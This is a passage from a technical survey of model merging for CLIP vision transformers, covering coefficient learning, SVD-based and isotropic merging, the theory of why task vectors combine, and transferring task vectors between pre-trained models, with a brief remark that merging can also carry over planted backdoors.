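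*AdaMerging* (2023) leaves the task vectors unedited and adjusts the coefficients instead, usually with one coefficient for each task in each layer. It needs images from every task but no labels. In place of the error, which cannot be computed without labels, it minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely and low when it strongly favours one class. With ten classes, a uniform guess has an entropy of about 2.3, while a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has an entropy of about 0.5. The algorithm builds a merged model with the current coefficients, runs a batch of images from each task through it, computes the average entropy and adjusts the coefficients to lower it. It then repeats the cycle. The task vectors themselves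 stay fixed, so for eight tasks there are fewer than a thousand numbers to learn.

AdaMerging works well on the original benchmark, where de Jorge and colleagues measured 84.2% on ViT-B/32. But the comparison with other methods is not quite fair, because the original procedure learns its coefficients from the unlabelled test images.

Confidence is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since a model can be confidently wrong. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyMerge*, measured the correlation between entropy and true error on the eight tasks. It was moderate before the coefficients were trained and much weaker afterwards, and on Cars entropy and error diverged sharply. Xie and Lyu (2026), in *BD-Merging*, found that AdaMerging did substantially worse than the base model on tasks that were not part of the merge. Coefficients learned for eight tasks can therefore reduce the model's general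 ability.

### Treating each layer's update as a matrix

TIES and related methods treat a task vector as a list of separate numbers, although most of these numbers are entries in matrices, and a matrix's entries act together. The methods that brought the largest improvement in 2025 instead work on each layer's part of the task vector as a whole matrix, called the update matrix Δ.

Any matrix can be split by singular value decomposition (SVD) into a sum of simple components:

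Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ, which measures its strength. When the layer's input contains the pattern v, the component adds the pattern u to the output in proportion to σ. Within one matrix, the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions, so the components don't overlap. The components are ordered by strength, and the first few usually account for much of the update.

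Gargiulo and colleagues used this in a method called task singular vectors (TSV). For T tasks, it keeps roughly the strongest 1/T of each task's components and puts them side by side, which together fill the layer's available space. *Model Merging* points out that components from different tasks may overlap even though those from one task do not. If two tasks use nearly the same input direction, an image from either task activates both components, and both change its output.

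TSV therefore moves the collected directions as little as possible to make them all perpendicular to each other. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart would each turn outward by 15 degrees. To do this, TSV takes the SVD of the matrix U that holds all the output directions, U = PDQᵀ, and replaces U with PQᵀ. It does the same for the input directions. It then rebuilds the update from the adjusted directions and the original singular values, and adds it to the base model with a tuned λ.

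*AdaRank* (2025) questions the rule of keeping each task's strongest components. Its experiment added one task's components to a merged model that already contained the full task vectors of all the other tasks. The strongest components reduced the error on their own task the most, but they also interfered significantly with the other tasks, sometimes enough to outweigh the gain. Tasks also varied considerably in how many components they needed, so keeping the same number for each gives some tasks more than they need and others too few.

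*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sum of the task vectors instead. The sum is dominated by a few strong components that belong mostly to tasks that resemble one another. The digit and traffic-sign tasks support each other, as do the two tasks with overhead images, while textures, cars and the indoor and outdoor scenes of SUN397 have less in common with the rest. Marczak and colleagues measured how much of each task's update lay in the leading directions of the sum. Tasks with more overlap kept more of their fine-tuning gain after merging, with a correlation of 0.88. The cosine similarity between a task vector and the merged vector was almost no use for predicting how much gain a task kept.

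Marczak and colleagues' remedy, isotropic merging, gives every direction the same strength. The simpler version, Iso-C, takes the SVD of the summed update in each layer, replaces all the singular values with their average and rebuilds the matrix. Singular values of 6, 2 and 1 would all become 3. Averaging weakens the directions that many tasks share and strengthens the ones that only a few tasks use. When they moved gradually from the original singular values to equal ones, accuracy rose on every task.

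Some tasks may still have directions that barely appear in the sum. A second version, Iso-CTS, keeps the leading 80% of the common directions and replaces the remaining 20% with directions specific to individual tasks. To find these, it removes the part of each task's update that the common directions already cover and takes the strongest components of what remains. It then makes all the directions perpendicular to each other, as TSV does, and gives them equal strength. With eight tasks the two versions perform about equally well, but with 20 tasks Iso-CTS is up to 2.8 points more accurate.

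### Results for 8, 14 and 20 tasks

Researchers have extended the benchmark with six tasks, including flowers, pets, facial expressions and tissue samples, and then with another six, including food, clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The figures for simple averaging and the ESM method come from *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from de Jorge and colleagues. Both groups report the same accuracies for the base models and for the fine-tuned models, so the rows are comparable. The fine-tuned models are somewhat better than the ones Ilharco and colleagues first used.

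| Method | Images needed for merging | B/32, 8 tasks | B/32, 14 | B/32, 20 | L/14, 8 tasks | L/14, 14 | L/14, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 48.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| Simple averaging | none | 66.3 | 64.3 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Task arithmetic | labelled | 71.1 | 65.2 | 62.6 | 84.9 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| TIES | labelled | 74.8 | 67.8 | 64.8 | 86.9 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
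| AdaMerging | unlabelled | 84.2 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 91.4 | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| TSV | labelled | 85.8 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 93.0 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Iso-CTS | labelled | 86.5 | 81.6 | 78.2 | 94.8 | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| ESM | labelled and unlabelled | 88.4 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 94.8 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | – | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

The labelled images serve only to choose λ and similar settings. The figures for TSV and Iso-CTS look reliable, since de Jorge and colleagues got results within 0.3 points of those Marczak and colleagues had published. The figure for task arithmetic is less certain, because Marczak and colleagues reported only 60.5% with 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, which is below simple averaging. Averaging 20 task vectors is the same as task arithmetic with λ = 0.05, so a thorough search for λ should have done at least as well.

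Absolute accuracy understates how much is lost as tasks are added, because the base model is better at the newer tasks than at the original eight. Marczak and colleagues therefore divide the merged model's improvement over the base model by the improvement from separate fine-tuning, which gives the share of the fine-tuning gain that the merged model keeps. Calculated from the averages in the table, this share for task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 is 51% with eight tasks and 18% with 20. For ESM, it is 90% with eight tasks and 72% with 20.

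Larger models lose less when task vectors are merged. On ViT-L/14, task arithmetic keeps 65% of the gain with eight tasks and 37% with 20, while ESM keeps 97% and 85%. One likely reason is that larger models have wider layers, with more directions to divide among the tasks. A layer is 1,024 units wide in ViT-L/14 and 768 in ViT-B/32. With eight tasks on the larger model, the best methods are already within about a point of separate fine-tuning, so differences between methods are now easier to see on small models with many tasks.

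### Better results from 2026

Essential subspace merging (ESM) addresses a weakness of SVD, which ranks the components of an update by how much they change the weights. This ranking may not match how much they change the layer's output. The error from dropping a component depends on σ² times the average of (vᵀx)², where x is the layer's input, so a component with a small σ can still matter a great deal if its input direction v is common in the images. Li and colleagues run 32 unlabelled images per task through each fine-tuned model, record how the update shifts each layer's output, and keep the directions in which the output shifts most. They then make these directions orthogonal, much as TSV does. Finally, they rescale the update so that its larger parts grow and its smaller parts shrink.

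Most of the improvement over TSV comes from the rescaling. On ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, TSV reaches 77.1% in their tests. Choosing the directions by their effect on the output raises this to 78.1%, and the rescaling raises it to 81.3%. The choice of images makes little difference. Random ImageNet photographs gave 88.3% on eight tasks, compared with 88.4% for images from the tasks themselves, and four images per task were enough for robust results. A developer without task data could therefore carry out this step, but would still need a way to choose the overall scale.

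Jung and colleagues report higher figures for their method, SyMerge. With 8, 14 and 20 tasks, they report 90.1%, 88.7% and 88.6% on ViT-B/32, and 94.1%, 92.8% and 93.2% on ViT-L/14. The 20-task results correspond to normalised accuracies of 98% and 99% respectively. Like AdaMerging, SyMerge learns layer-wise coefficients from unlabelled test images. It trains the merged model to give the same answers as the source model for each task, whereas AdaMerging minimises entropy. SyMerge also trains one layer separately for every task.

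That extra layer makes SyMerge hard to compare with the methods in the table, because the merged model has a small task-specific part as well as a shared encoder, and the user has to know which task an image belongs to. When Jung and colleagues learned only the coefficients, they got 84.6% with eight tasks, about the same as the 84.2% that isotropic merging reached on their source models. With 20 tasks they got 81.6%, compared with 76.9% for isotropic merging. Imitating the source models thus helps by itself when there are many tasks, but the separate layers account for much of SyMerge's lead.

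In the same study, Jung and colleagues tested the effect of a single bad source model by replacing the traffic-sign model with random weights of the same mean and spread. The average accuracy of task arithmetic fell from 69.1% to 6.0%, and AdaMerging did no better. SyMerge failed on the traffic-sign task but still averaged 88.1% on the other seven.

De Jorge and colleagues remove the need for labelled images by using 128 unlabelled images per task to choose λ and the other settings. They pick the values that bring the merged encoder's features as close as possible to those of each fine-tuned model. Averaged over the two models and three task sets in the table, this loses at most 0.2 points for task arithmetic, TSV and Iso-CTS. Most of the methods marked "labelled" can therefore work without labels if the developer has the source models and a few suitable images.

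### Beyond CLIP classification

The ranking in the table does not hold for every kind of vision model. Most vision systems also have a decoder, a trained component that turns the encoder's features into an output such as a depth map. After a merge, the developer has to retrain the decoders, which can take hours or days for each merge setting tried. De Jorge and colleagues used their feature comparison to avoid most of this retraining and tested the methods in two settings that use decoders.

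In the first, they merged four models that label the points in laser scans of streets, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The base model had a normalised performance of 84.1%. Task arithmetic reached 97.2%, close to the 97.9% of TSV and Iso-CTS, while TIES reached only 87.9%.

The second setting combined four very different tasks: labelling the regions of an image, estimating depth, reconstructing human bodies in 3D and locating a camera. Task arithmetic reached 95.6%, compared with 93.6% for TSV, 93.4% for Iso-CTS and 92.9% for the base model. With DINOv2 as the base model instead, Iso-CTS was again the best method.

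De Jorge and colleagues suspect that the length of the task vectors explains part of this. The CLIP vectors all come from the same training recipe and have similar lengths. In the other two settings the vectors were longer and very unequal, so the longest ones dominated the sum. When they merged subsets of the mixed tasks, adding the human-body task, which had a long vector, reversed the ranking of the methods. But shortening all the vectors to the same length did not help. Public checkpoints are more likely to have vectors of unequal length than of similar length, as in the CLIP benchmark, so it is worth including plain task arithmetic in any comparison of methods for merging them.

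Some tasks may be unsuited to sharing a model. *GRAM* (2026) groups tasks whose updates use similar directions and merges each group into its own model. This reduces conflicts within each merge but requires storing several models and choosing between them.

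## Why adding weights can combine skills

Adding two task vectors to a model often gives it both skills. There is no general reason to expect this, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Nearly perpendicular task vectors

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic", which introduced the method, also gave the oldest explanation. It speculated that task vectors add up with little interference because they are nearly orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the eight CLIP task vectors is usually close to zero, though it is higher between related tasks, such as the digit and traffic-sign tasks or the two with overhead images.

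Low cosine similarity is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. Two random vectors with 100 million entries typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.0001. Marczak and colleagues even found that overlapping tasks tend to merge better.

A more basic problem is that cosine similarity compares the task vectors only with each other, while interference also depends on how the network responds to them. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give the condition that matters. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the model's output on an image x, which tells how fast the output changes as each weight changes. For small weight changes, adding task B's vector leaves the output on task A's images unchanged if

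τ_B · ∇f(x) = 0 for every image x of task A,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. Suppose a model has two weights, with τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, 1). If the output on task A's images depends equally on both weights, with gradient (1, 1), then adding τ_B shifts that output by 1, as much as adding τ_A does. Task vectors can also overlap without interfering. With three weights, τ_A = (1, 0, 2) and τ_B = (0, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but they don't interfere if the output on task A's images depends only on the first weight and the output on task B's images depends only on the second.

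### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, moved the question from the weights to the model's outputs. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its output only on images from that vector's own task. For T tasks with separate sets of images D₁, …, D_T, this means that

f(x; θ_pre + Σₜ λₜτₜ) = f(x; θ_pre + λᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ,

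f(x; θ_pre + Σₜ λₜτₜ) = f(x; θ_pre) if x is in none of the sets.

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on image x. If the property holds for a digit vector and a satellite vector, the merged model gives the same output on a digit as a model with only the digit vector added, and the same output on a photograph of a dog as the base model.

Real models satisfy this only approximately. To measure how closely, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the disentanglement error of two task vectors:

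ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σₜ E[ dist( f(x; θ_pre + λₜτₜ), f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ) ].

The sum runs over the two tasks, and E is the average over images from task t. For classifiers, dist is 1 if the two models choose different classes and 0 otherwise. If adding the satellite vector changes 3% of the predictions on digits, and adding the digit vector changes 5% of the predictions on satellite images, ξ is 0.08. ξ can be at most 2. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed ξ on 2,048 test images per dataset, for 20 values of each coefficient between −3 and 3.

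Measuring ξ requires no labels because it compares models with each other, not with the right answers, so a low ξ doesn't mean that the merged model is accurate. ξ also counts cases where adding the second vector corrects a mistake, as may happen with two digit-recognition tasks, so a high value doesn't always indicate harm.

For CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was very low in a region around the base weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits with the best λ usually being below 1. When models were compared on textures and SUN397, the region of low error was larger for larger models, which may help explain why they lose less performance when merged. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less when the model has more weights.

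### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

An earlier hypothesis was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. A curve looks like its tangent line close to the point of contact, and a network has a similar approximation close to its base weights:

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre).

This linearised model is linear in its weights, though it is still a complicated function of the image. Adding two task vectors therefore changes its output by exactly the sum of the changes each would make alone.

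In ordinary networks, the effects of separate weight changes don't simply add up. If an output is the product of two weights that both start at 1, raising either weight by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, but raising both gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, an increase of 1.25 instead of 1. Linearising removes the extra 0.25, which comes from the interaction between the two changes. The direct effect of one task's vector on another task's images, τ_B · ∇f(x), remains, so tasks can still interfere in a linearised model.

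Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the hypothesis by putting ordinary task vectors into the linearised model. Accuracy fell substantially, both on single tasks and after merging, so fine-tuning had not stayed in the linear range. They then fine-tuned the linearised model itself, so that training could find the best weights for it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the eight tasks, after adding all the task vectors or subtracting one at a time. For subtraction, lower is better.

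| Model | Addition, ordinary | Addition, ordinary vectors in linearised model | Addition, linearised fine-tuning | Subtraction, ordinary | Subtraction, linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 76.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Linearity can't be the full explanation, because the drop in the third column shows that ordinary merging evidently depends on non-linear effects too. But linearised fine-tuning produced more disentangled models. It raised accuracy after addition by 3.4 to 5.8 points and made subtraction much more effective, with ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the ordinary models'. On ViT-B/32, normalised accuracy after addition rose from 76.5% to 85.4%.

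The linearised model also makes the source of disentanglement clearer. Fine-tuning it on task B changes its output on a new image x by a weighted sum over the training images xₙ, where each term contains the product ∇f(xₙ) · ∇f(x). Task B's vector therefore has little effect on task A's images if the two kinds of image have nearly orthogonal gradients. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this separation in CLIP ViT-B/32, using 200 training images per dataset. They decomposed the matrix of these products and found that the components used to learn RESISC45 were much stronger on RESISC45 images than on images of cars.

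Linearised models take two to three times as long to make a prediction because they compute the gradient term as well as the ordinary output. Training them takes roughly twice the compute and memory. The developer also has to fine-tune every source model in linearised form, which excludes nearly all public checkpoints. Later merging methods such as TSV reach higher accuracy with ordinary checkpoints, so linearised fine-tuning has probably been more useful for understanding interference than for avoiding it.

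### What pre-training contributes

A shared starting point is not enough for disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with vision transformers that started from random weights instead of CLIP's. The ViT-B/32 models reached an average of 48.5% on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors gave a model with 5.5% accuracy, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. The larger models failed in the same way, and linearised fine-tuning did not help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that disentanglement arises in pre-training. Training from scratch probably also moves the weights much further than fine-tuning does, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of what the network learns in pre-training from the effect of smaller weight changes afterwards.

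Liu and colleagues object that disentanglement describes a successful merge without explaining it. They propose that the cause is task-feature specialisation, meaning that different tasks rely on different features within a layer. For example, a model might use one set of features for cars and another for digits. They prove that complete specialisation is sufficient for disentanglement if the linear approximation holds. Complete specialisation also implies that weight-matrix columns belonging to different tasks are orthogonal. In the base CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between columns do cluster sharply around 90 degrees.

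That observation is suggestive at best. Random columns with 768 entries would also meet at angles within a few degrees of 90. Liu and colleagues treat orthogonality as a clue to specialisation, not as a cause of disentanglement. They acknowledge that complete specialisation is rare, because tasks such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs share features. They therefore add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each layer's weight update towards orthogonality, and report that this consistently improves several task arithmetic methods.

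### Cross-task linearity

Another explanation concerns the features inside the network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared models that had started from the same base and learned different tasks. When they interpolated the weights of two such models, the features at each layer were approximately the same mixture of the two models' features:

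f⁽ℓ⁾(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ α f⁽ℓ⁾(θᵢ) + (1 − α) f⁽ℓ⁾(θⱼ).

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, f⁽ℓ⁾ is the list of features at layer ℓ, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the first model. Zhou and colleagues call this cross-task linearity. They checked the direction and length of the features in small networks trained on rotated digits or groups of CIFAR-100 classes, and in CLIP models fine-tuned on the eight tasks.

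Cross-task linearity is compatible with the finding that CLIP's fine-tuning is not linear, because the two results concern different approximations. The linearised model predicts a fine-tuned network's behaviour from the base model's gradient alone. Cross-task linearity describes only the networks obtained by interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, which may themselves have changed non-linearly from the base model.

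It applies to task arithmetic because adding two task vectors gives the same weights as averaging two models, each edited with one of the vectors at twice the strength. The weights θ_pre + λ(τ_A + τ_B) are exactly halfway between θ_pre + 2λτ_A and θ_pre + 2λτ_B, so the merged model's features should be close to the average of those two models' features.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaged features are still useful for both tasks. They ran each image through two edited versions of ViT-B/32, averaged the two sets of features after the ninth block of layers, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. The averaged features kept enough information from both models to work well on both tasks, whereas the features of either model alone worked only for that model's task.

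The base model lies halfway between θ_pre + λτ and θ_pre − λτ, so subtracting the task vector τ should remove from the features roughly what adding it would put in. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted that change directly from the features of ViT-L/14, accuracy on the target task fell sharply, while accuracy on the pre-training task stayed nearly constant.

The property also helps explain why model soups perform almost as well as ensembles. Zhou and colleagues took 20 of the 72 ImageNet models from the soup experiment and tested all 1,140 groups of three. The accuracy from averaging a group's weights rose with the accuracy from averaging its outputs.

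Pre-training was again important. In experiments with ResNet-18, cross-task linearity held more accurately with more pre-training and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues also show that, under cross-task linearity, a merged model's output is approximately a sum of terms, one for each task vector and one for the base model. This is weaker than weight disentanglement, because a task's term need not vanish on other tasks' images. Cross-task linearity is also a strong assumption when there are many tasks. With eight vectors at λ = 0.3, it would have to hold for models edited with 2.7 times a full task vector, far outside the region where ξ is low.

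### How far the models can move

Cross-task linearity breaks down when the two models are too far apart. Zhou and colleagues derived a limit on the error that includes an unspecified remainder term. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, removed the remainder by considering the whole path between the two models:

‖Δ(α)‖ ≤ α(1 − α) · λ_max · ‖δ‖² / 2.

The symbols have the following meanings:

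- Δ(α) is the deviation from linearity, the difference between the interpolated model's features and the mixture of the two models' features, and ‖Δ(α)‖ is its size.
- α is the position on the straight line between the models, with 0 at one model and 1 at the other.
- δ = θⱼ − θᵢ is the difference between their weights, and ‖δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- λ_max is an upper bound on the curvature along the line, meaning how quickly the gradient of the features changes as the weights change. It is not a scaling coefficient, despite the similar symbol.

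The one-weight function f(w) = w², whose curvature is 2 everywhere, illustrates the formula. Halfway between w = 0 and w = d, the function equals d²/4, which is d²/4 less than d²/2, the average of its values at the two ends. The formula gives the same difference, ½ × ½ × 2 × d² / 2 = d²/4.

For a case closer to merging, suppose that λ_max is 0.4 and that the merged model classifies correctly as long as its features are within 0.5 of the average. (These numbers are invented.) Halfway between the models, α is 0.5 and the bound is 0.05 × ‖δ‖². If two orthogonal task vectors both have length r, then ‖δ‖² = 2r² by Pythagoras' theorem, so the bound is 0.1 × r². With r = 1, the deviation is at most 0.1, which is within the tolerance. With r = 3 it can reach 0.9, and with r = 5 it can reach 2.5, so models five times as far from the base can deviate 25 times as much.

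The scaling coefficient has the same effect. The example so far uses plain averaging, where λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the merged model lies halfway between two models, each edited with twice its full task vector, so the possible deviation is four times as large. This is another reason a λ below 1 often works best.

The bound is a worst case, so a merge can still succeed when the bound exceeds the tolerance, but linearity no longer guarantees it. Zhou and colleagues tested their version of the bound, which uses the loss instead of the features, on ResNet-20 models trained on a single dataset. Curvature times squared distance explained about 90% of the variation in the deviation, compared with 84% for distance alone and 78% for curvature alone. These results support the form of the bound, but they don't show that it holds for merging CLIP models across tasks.

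Its practical advice is to keep source models close to the base and to merge them in flat regions, where curvature is low. Zhu and colleagues add that a merge closer to one of the two models is safer, because α(1 − α) is largest at 0.5. At α = 0.9 the bound is 36% of its value at 0.5, but the other model then contributes only a tenth of the features. The bound could also explain why high learning rates and very long fine-tuning harm merging, if both move models further from the base. But in the ResNet-18 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the length of fine-tuning had little effect on linearity, so distance may not be the main reason long fine-tuning hurts merging.

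### Guarantees for a simple transformer

None of these results shows that a merged model will classify new images correctly. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove such guarantees without linearising the model, but for a very simple transformer with one layer and one attention head, which learns tasks with only two classes. Each input consists of many small pieces. Each task has one pattern, and an input's label depends on whether more of its pieces contain that pattern or its opposite. The remaining pieces contain neither.

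The guarantees depend on the correlation ρ between the patterns of two tasks. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. The merged model adds the full vector of task 1 and a scaled vector of task 2 to the pretrained weights: θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂.

For irrelevant and aligned tasks, Li and colleagues prove that the model has a low error on both if

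λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β,

where β is a small number that depends on the fine-tuning. The error on task 1 can grow with λβ, so λ must not be too large either. Irrelevant tasks need a λ of about 1. With ρ = 0.9, slightly more than 0.1 is enough, because task 1's vector already does most of the work. For contradictory tasks, no λ gives a low error on both.

Forgetting task 2 while keeping task 1 follows almost the opposite pattern. For irrelevant tasks, λ can be zero or negative, but not too far below zero. For contradictory tasks, a range of negative values works. For aligned tasks, the guarantee holds only if the alignment isn't too strong, and λ is then zero or slightly positive, so the developer leaves out most or all of task 2's vector rather than subtracting it.

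Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a real vision transformer, ViT-Small/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Each task was to tell odd digits from even ones, but the tasks differed in how well a digit's colour predicted the answer. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In task 2, the colours were random in the irrelevant version, 90% followed the same rule in the aligned version, and 95% followed the opposite rule in the contradictory version. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best λ for each goal.

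| Relation of task 2 to task 1 | Goal | Best λ | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | learn both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Irrelevant | forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | learn both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | forget task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | learn both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results agree with the theory, but the word "forgetting" could mislead here, because the edited models had probably learned to use the digit's colour and ignore its shape. A classifier that looked only at colour would score 95% on task 1, and 50%, 90% and 5% on the three versions of task 2, which almost exactly matches the rows for forgetting.

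Another theorem covers tasks that nobody has fine-tuned on. If the new task's pattern is partly a combination of known patterns, a suitable combination of their vectors is guaranteed to work. Let γᵢ be the correlation between the new pattern and the pattern of task i, and assume that the known patterns are orthogonal. The coefficients must then satisfy

Σᵢ λᵢγᵢ ≥ 1 + c and Σᵢ λᵢγᵢ² ≥ 1 + c,

for some c between 0 and 1, and each |λᵢ|β must be no more than c. For a single known task with γ = 0.8 and c = 0.02, λ has to be at least 1.59, well above the values that usually work for merging. In a test with coloured digits, coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 for two source models gave 91.7% on a new task. The better source model alone reached 88.1%, and fine-tuning on the new task reached 92.2%.

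Li and colleagues also prove that the guarantees still hold when a developer removes the smallest rows of a task vector or replaces each update matrix with its strongest component. This gives some theoretical support to trimming methods such as TIES. But one component is enough only because each task in their proof has one pattern, and real tasks would need more components.

This theory differs most from practice in its starting point. The mathematical model starts from small random weights, but addition failed completely from such weights in the experiments with real vision transformers. The proofs therefore can't explain what pre-training contributes. They are more useful for showing how the relation between tasks affects the choice of λ, and that no value of λ works well for some pairs of tasks.

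### Wanted and unwanted skills

These explanations apply to skills that an attacker has planted as well as to those the developer wants. Weight disentanglement concerns how outputs change on a set of images, and that set can be images containing a backdoor trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor and a model's clean skills can even pass the same disentanglement test. Under cross-task linearity, merging likewise mixes all of the source models' features, whatever their purpose.

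Zhu and colleagues write the task vector of a backdoored source model as the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part, and merging adds both. In the theory of Li and colleagues, a task is a pattern that determines a label, so a trigger can define a task just as a digit can. A trigger unrelated to the other tasks would count as irrelevant to them, and addition provably works for irrelevant tasks. Merging methods that better preserve each source model's skills may therefore also better preserve its backdoors.

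## Moving a task vector to a different pre-trained model

The merges described so far combine models fine-tuned from the same base model. But when a new version replaces the base model, as happens with CLIP, the old task vectors are usually of little use with it. Fine-tuning the new version repeats the work and needs training data that may no longer exist. Since 2025, researchers have tried instead to convert the old vectors to work with the new model. In the formulas below, A is the old base model, B is the new one, and τ_A is a task vector made from A.

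### Why plain addition fails

Separately trained models usually have their units in different orders, so the same entry of a task vector can act on different features. Suppose that in one layer of model A, the first unit responds to round shapes and the second to stripes, while model B has the same two units in the opposite order. A task vector that strengthens A's response to round shapes will then strengthen B's response to stripes.

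The features of two models can also differ by a rotation. If A represents "round" as (1, 0) and "striped" as (0, 1), B might represent them as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In each pair, the two vectors are at right angles and have length 1, so both pairs hold the same information, but reordering the coordinates can't turn one pair into the other.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, found signs that two CLIP ViT-B/16 models with different pre-training data organised images in much the same way but in different coordinates. They compared activations, the numbers that enter or leave a layer. Images with similar activations in one model also tended to have similar activations in the other, but the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same image was extremely low.

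Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, measured how well task vectors from one pre-trained model, A, work when added to another, B. Both models were ViT-B/16, so the vectors had the right shape. A was pre-trained on DataComp-XL and B on LAION-2B, two collections of captioned web images. Adding A's task vectors to B raised B's average accuracy on five of the eight usual datasets from 54.45% to 54.78%. Fine-tuning B directly gave 94.73%. With ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 58.53% to 58.99%, compared with 95.31% for direct fine-tuning.

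These figures understate the harm from plain addition, because the study chose the scaling coefficient λ on held-out images, and a λ close to zero leaves B almost unchanged. When Son and colleagues added the vectors without tuning λ, using the same pair of pre-training datasets, average accuracy across all eight tasks fell from 62.19% to 54.24%, and accuracy on house numbers fell from 50.05% to 20.33%.

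### Matching units by permutation

Git Re-Basin, a method from before this line of work, reorders A's units so that its weights resemble B's as closely as possible. It needs only the weights of the two base models and no images. For a single layer with weight matrices W_A and W_B, it looks for the reordering P that maximises

⟨W_B, P W_A⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose W_A has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and W_B has the rows (0.1, 1) and (1.9, 0). In the original order the total is 0.2. Swapping A's rows raises it to 4.8, so the method swaps them. A task vector that adds 0.3 to the first entry of A's first row should then add it to the first entry of B's second row.

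Reordering one layer's units also reorders the inputs of the next layer, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders chosen for its neighbours. Finding the best combination for a whole network is intractable, so Git Re-Basin optimises one layer's order at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until the result stops changing.

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) adapted permutation matching to task vectors and transformers in a method called TransFusion. A transformer's attention layers have several heads, groups of units that work in parallel. Permutation matching on its own can move units from one head to another, which changes what the layer computes. TransFusion first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on the order of the units, and then reorders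 the units within each pair. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so TransFusion also puts both in the same order before the addition.

Finally, it applies the same reordering to τ_A and adds the result to B. A developer needs to match the two base models only once, however many task vectors they move.

The table gives the change in B's accuracy in percentage points at λ = 1, for two ViT-B/16 models with different pre-training data. Before the transfer, B's accuracy on these datasets was between 43% and 49%.

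| Method | EuroSAT | DTD | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | −7.62 | −0.15 | −5.39 | −22.00 |
| Git Re-Basin | +0.95 | −0.91 | +0.76 | +0.79 |
| TransFusion | +4.95 | +0.21 | +1.10 | +3.64 |

Permutation matching prevents most of the damage but transfers little of the fine-tuned skill. After transfer with TransFusion, accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, stayed within half a point of B's, so the transfer did little harm to other abilities.

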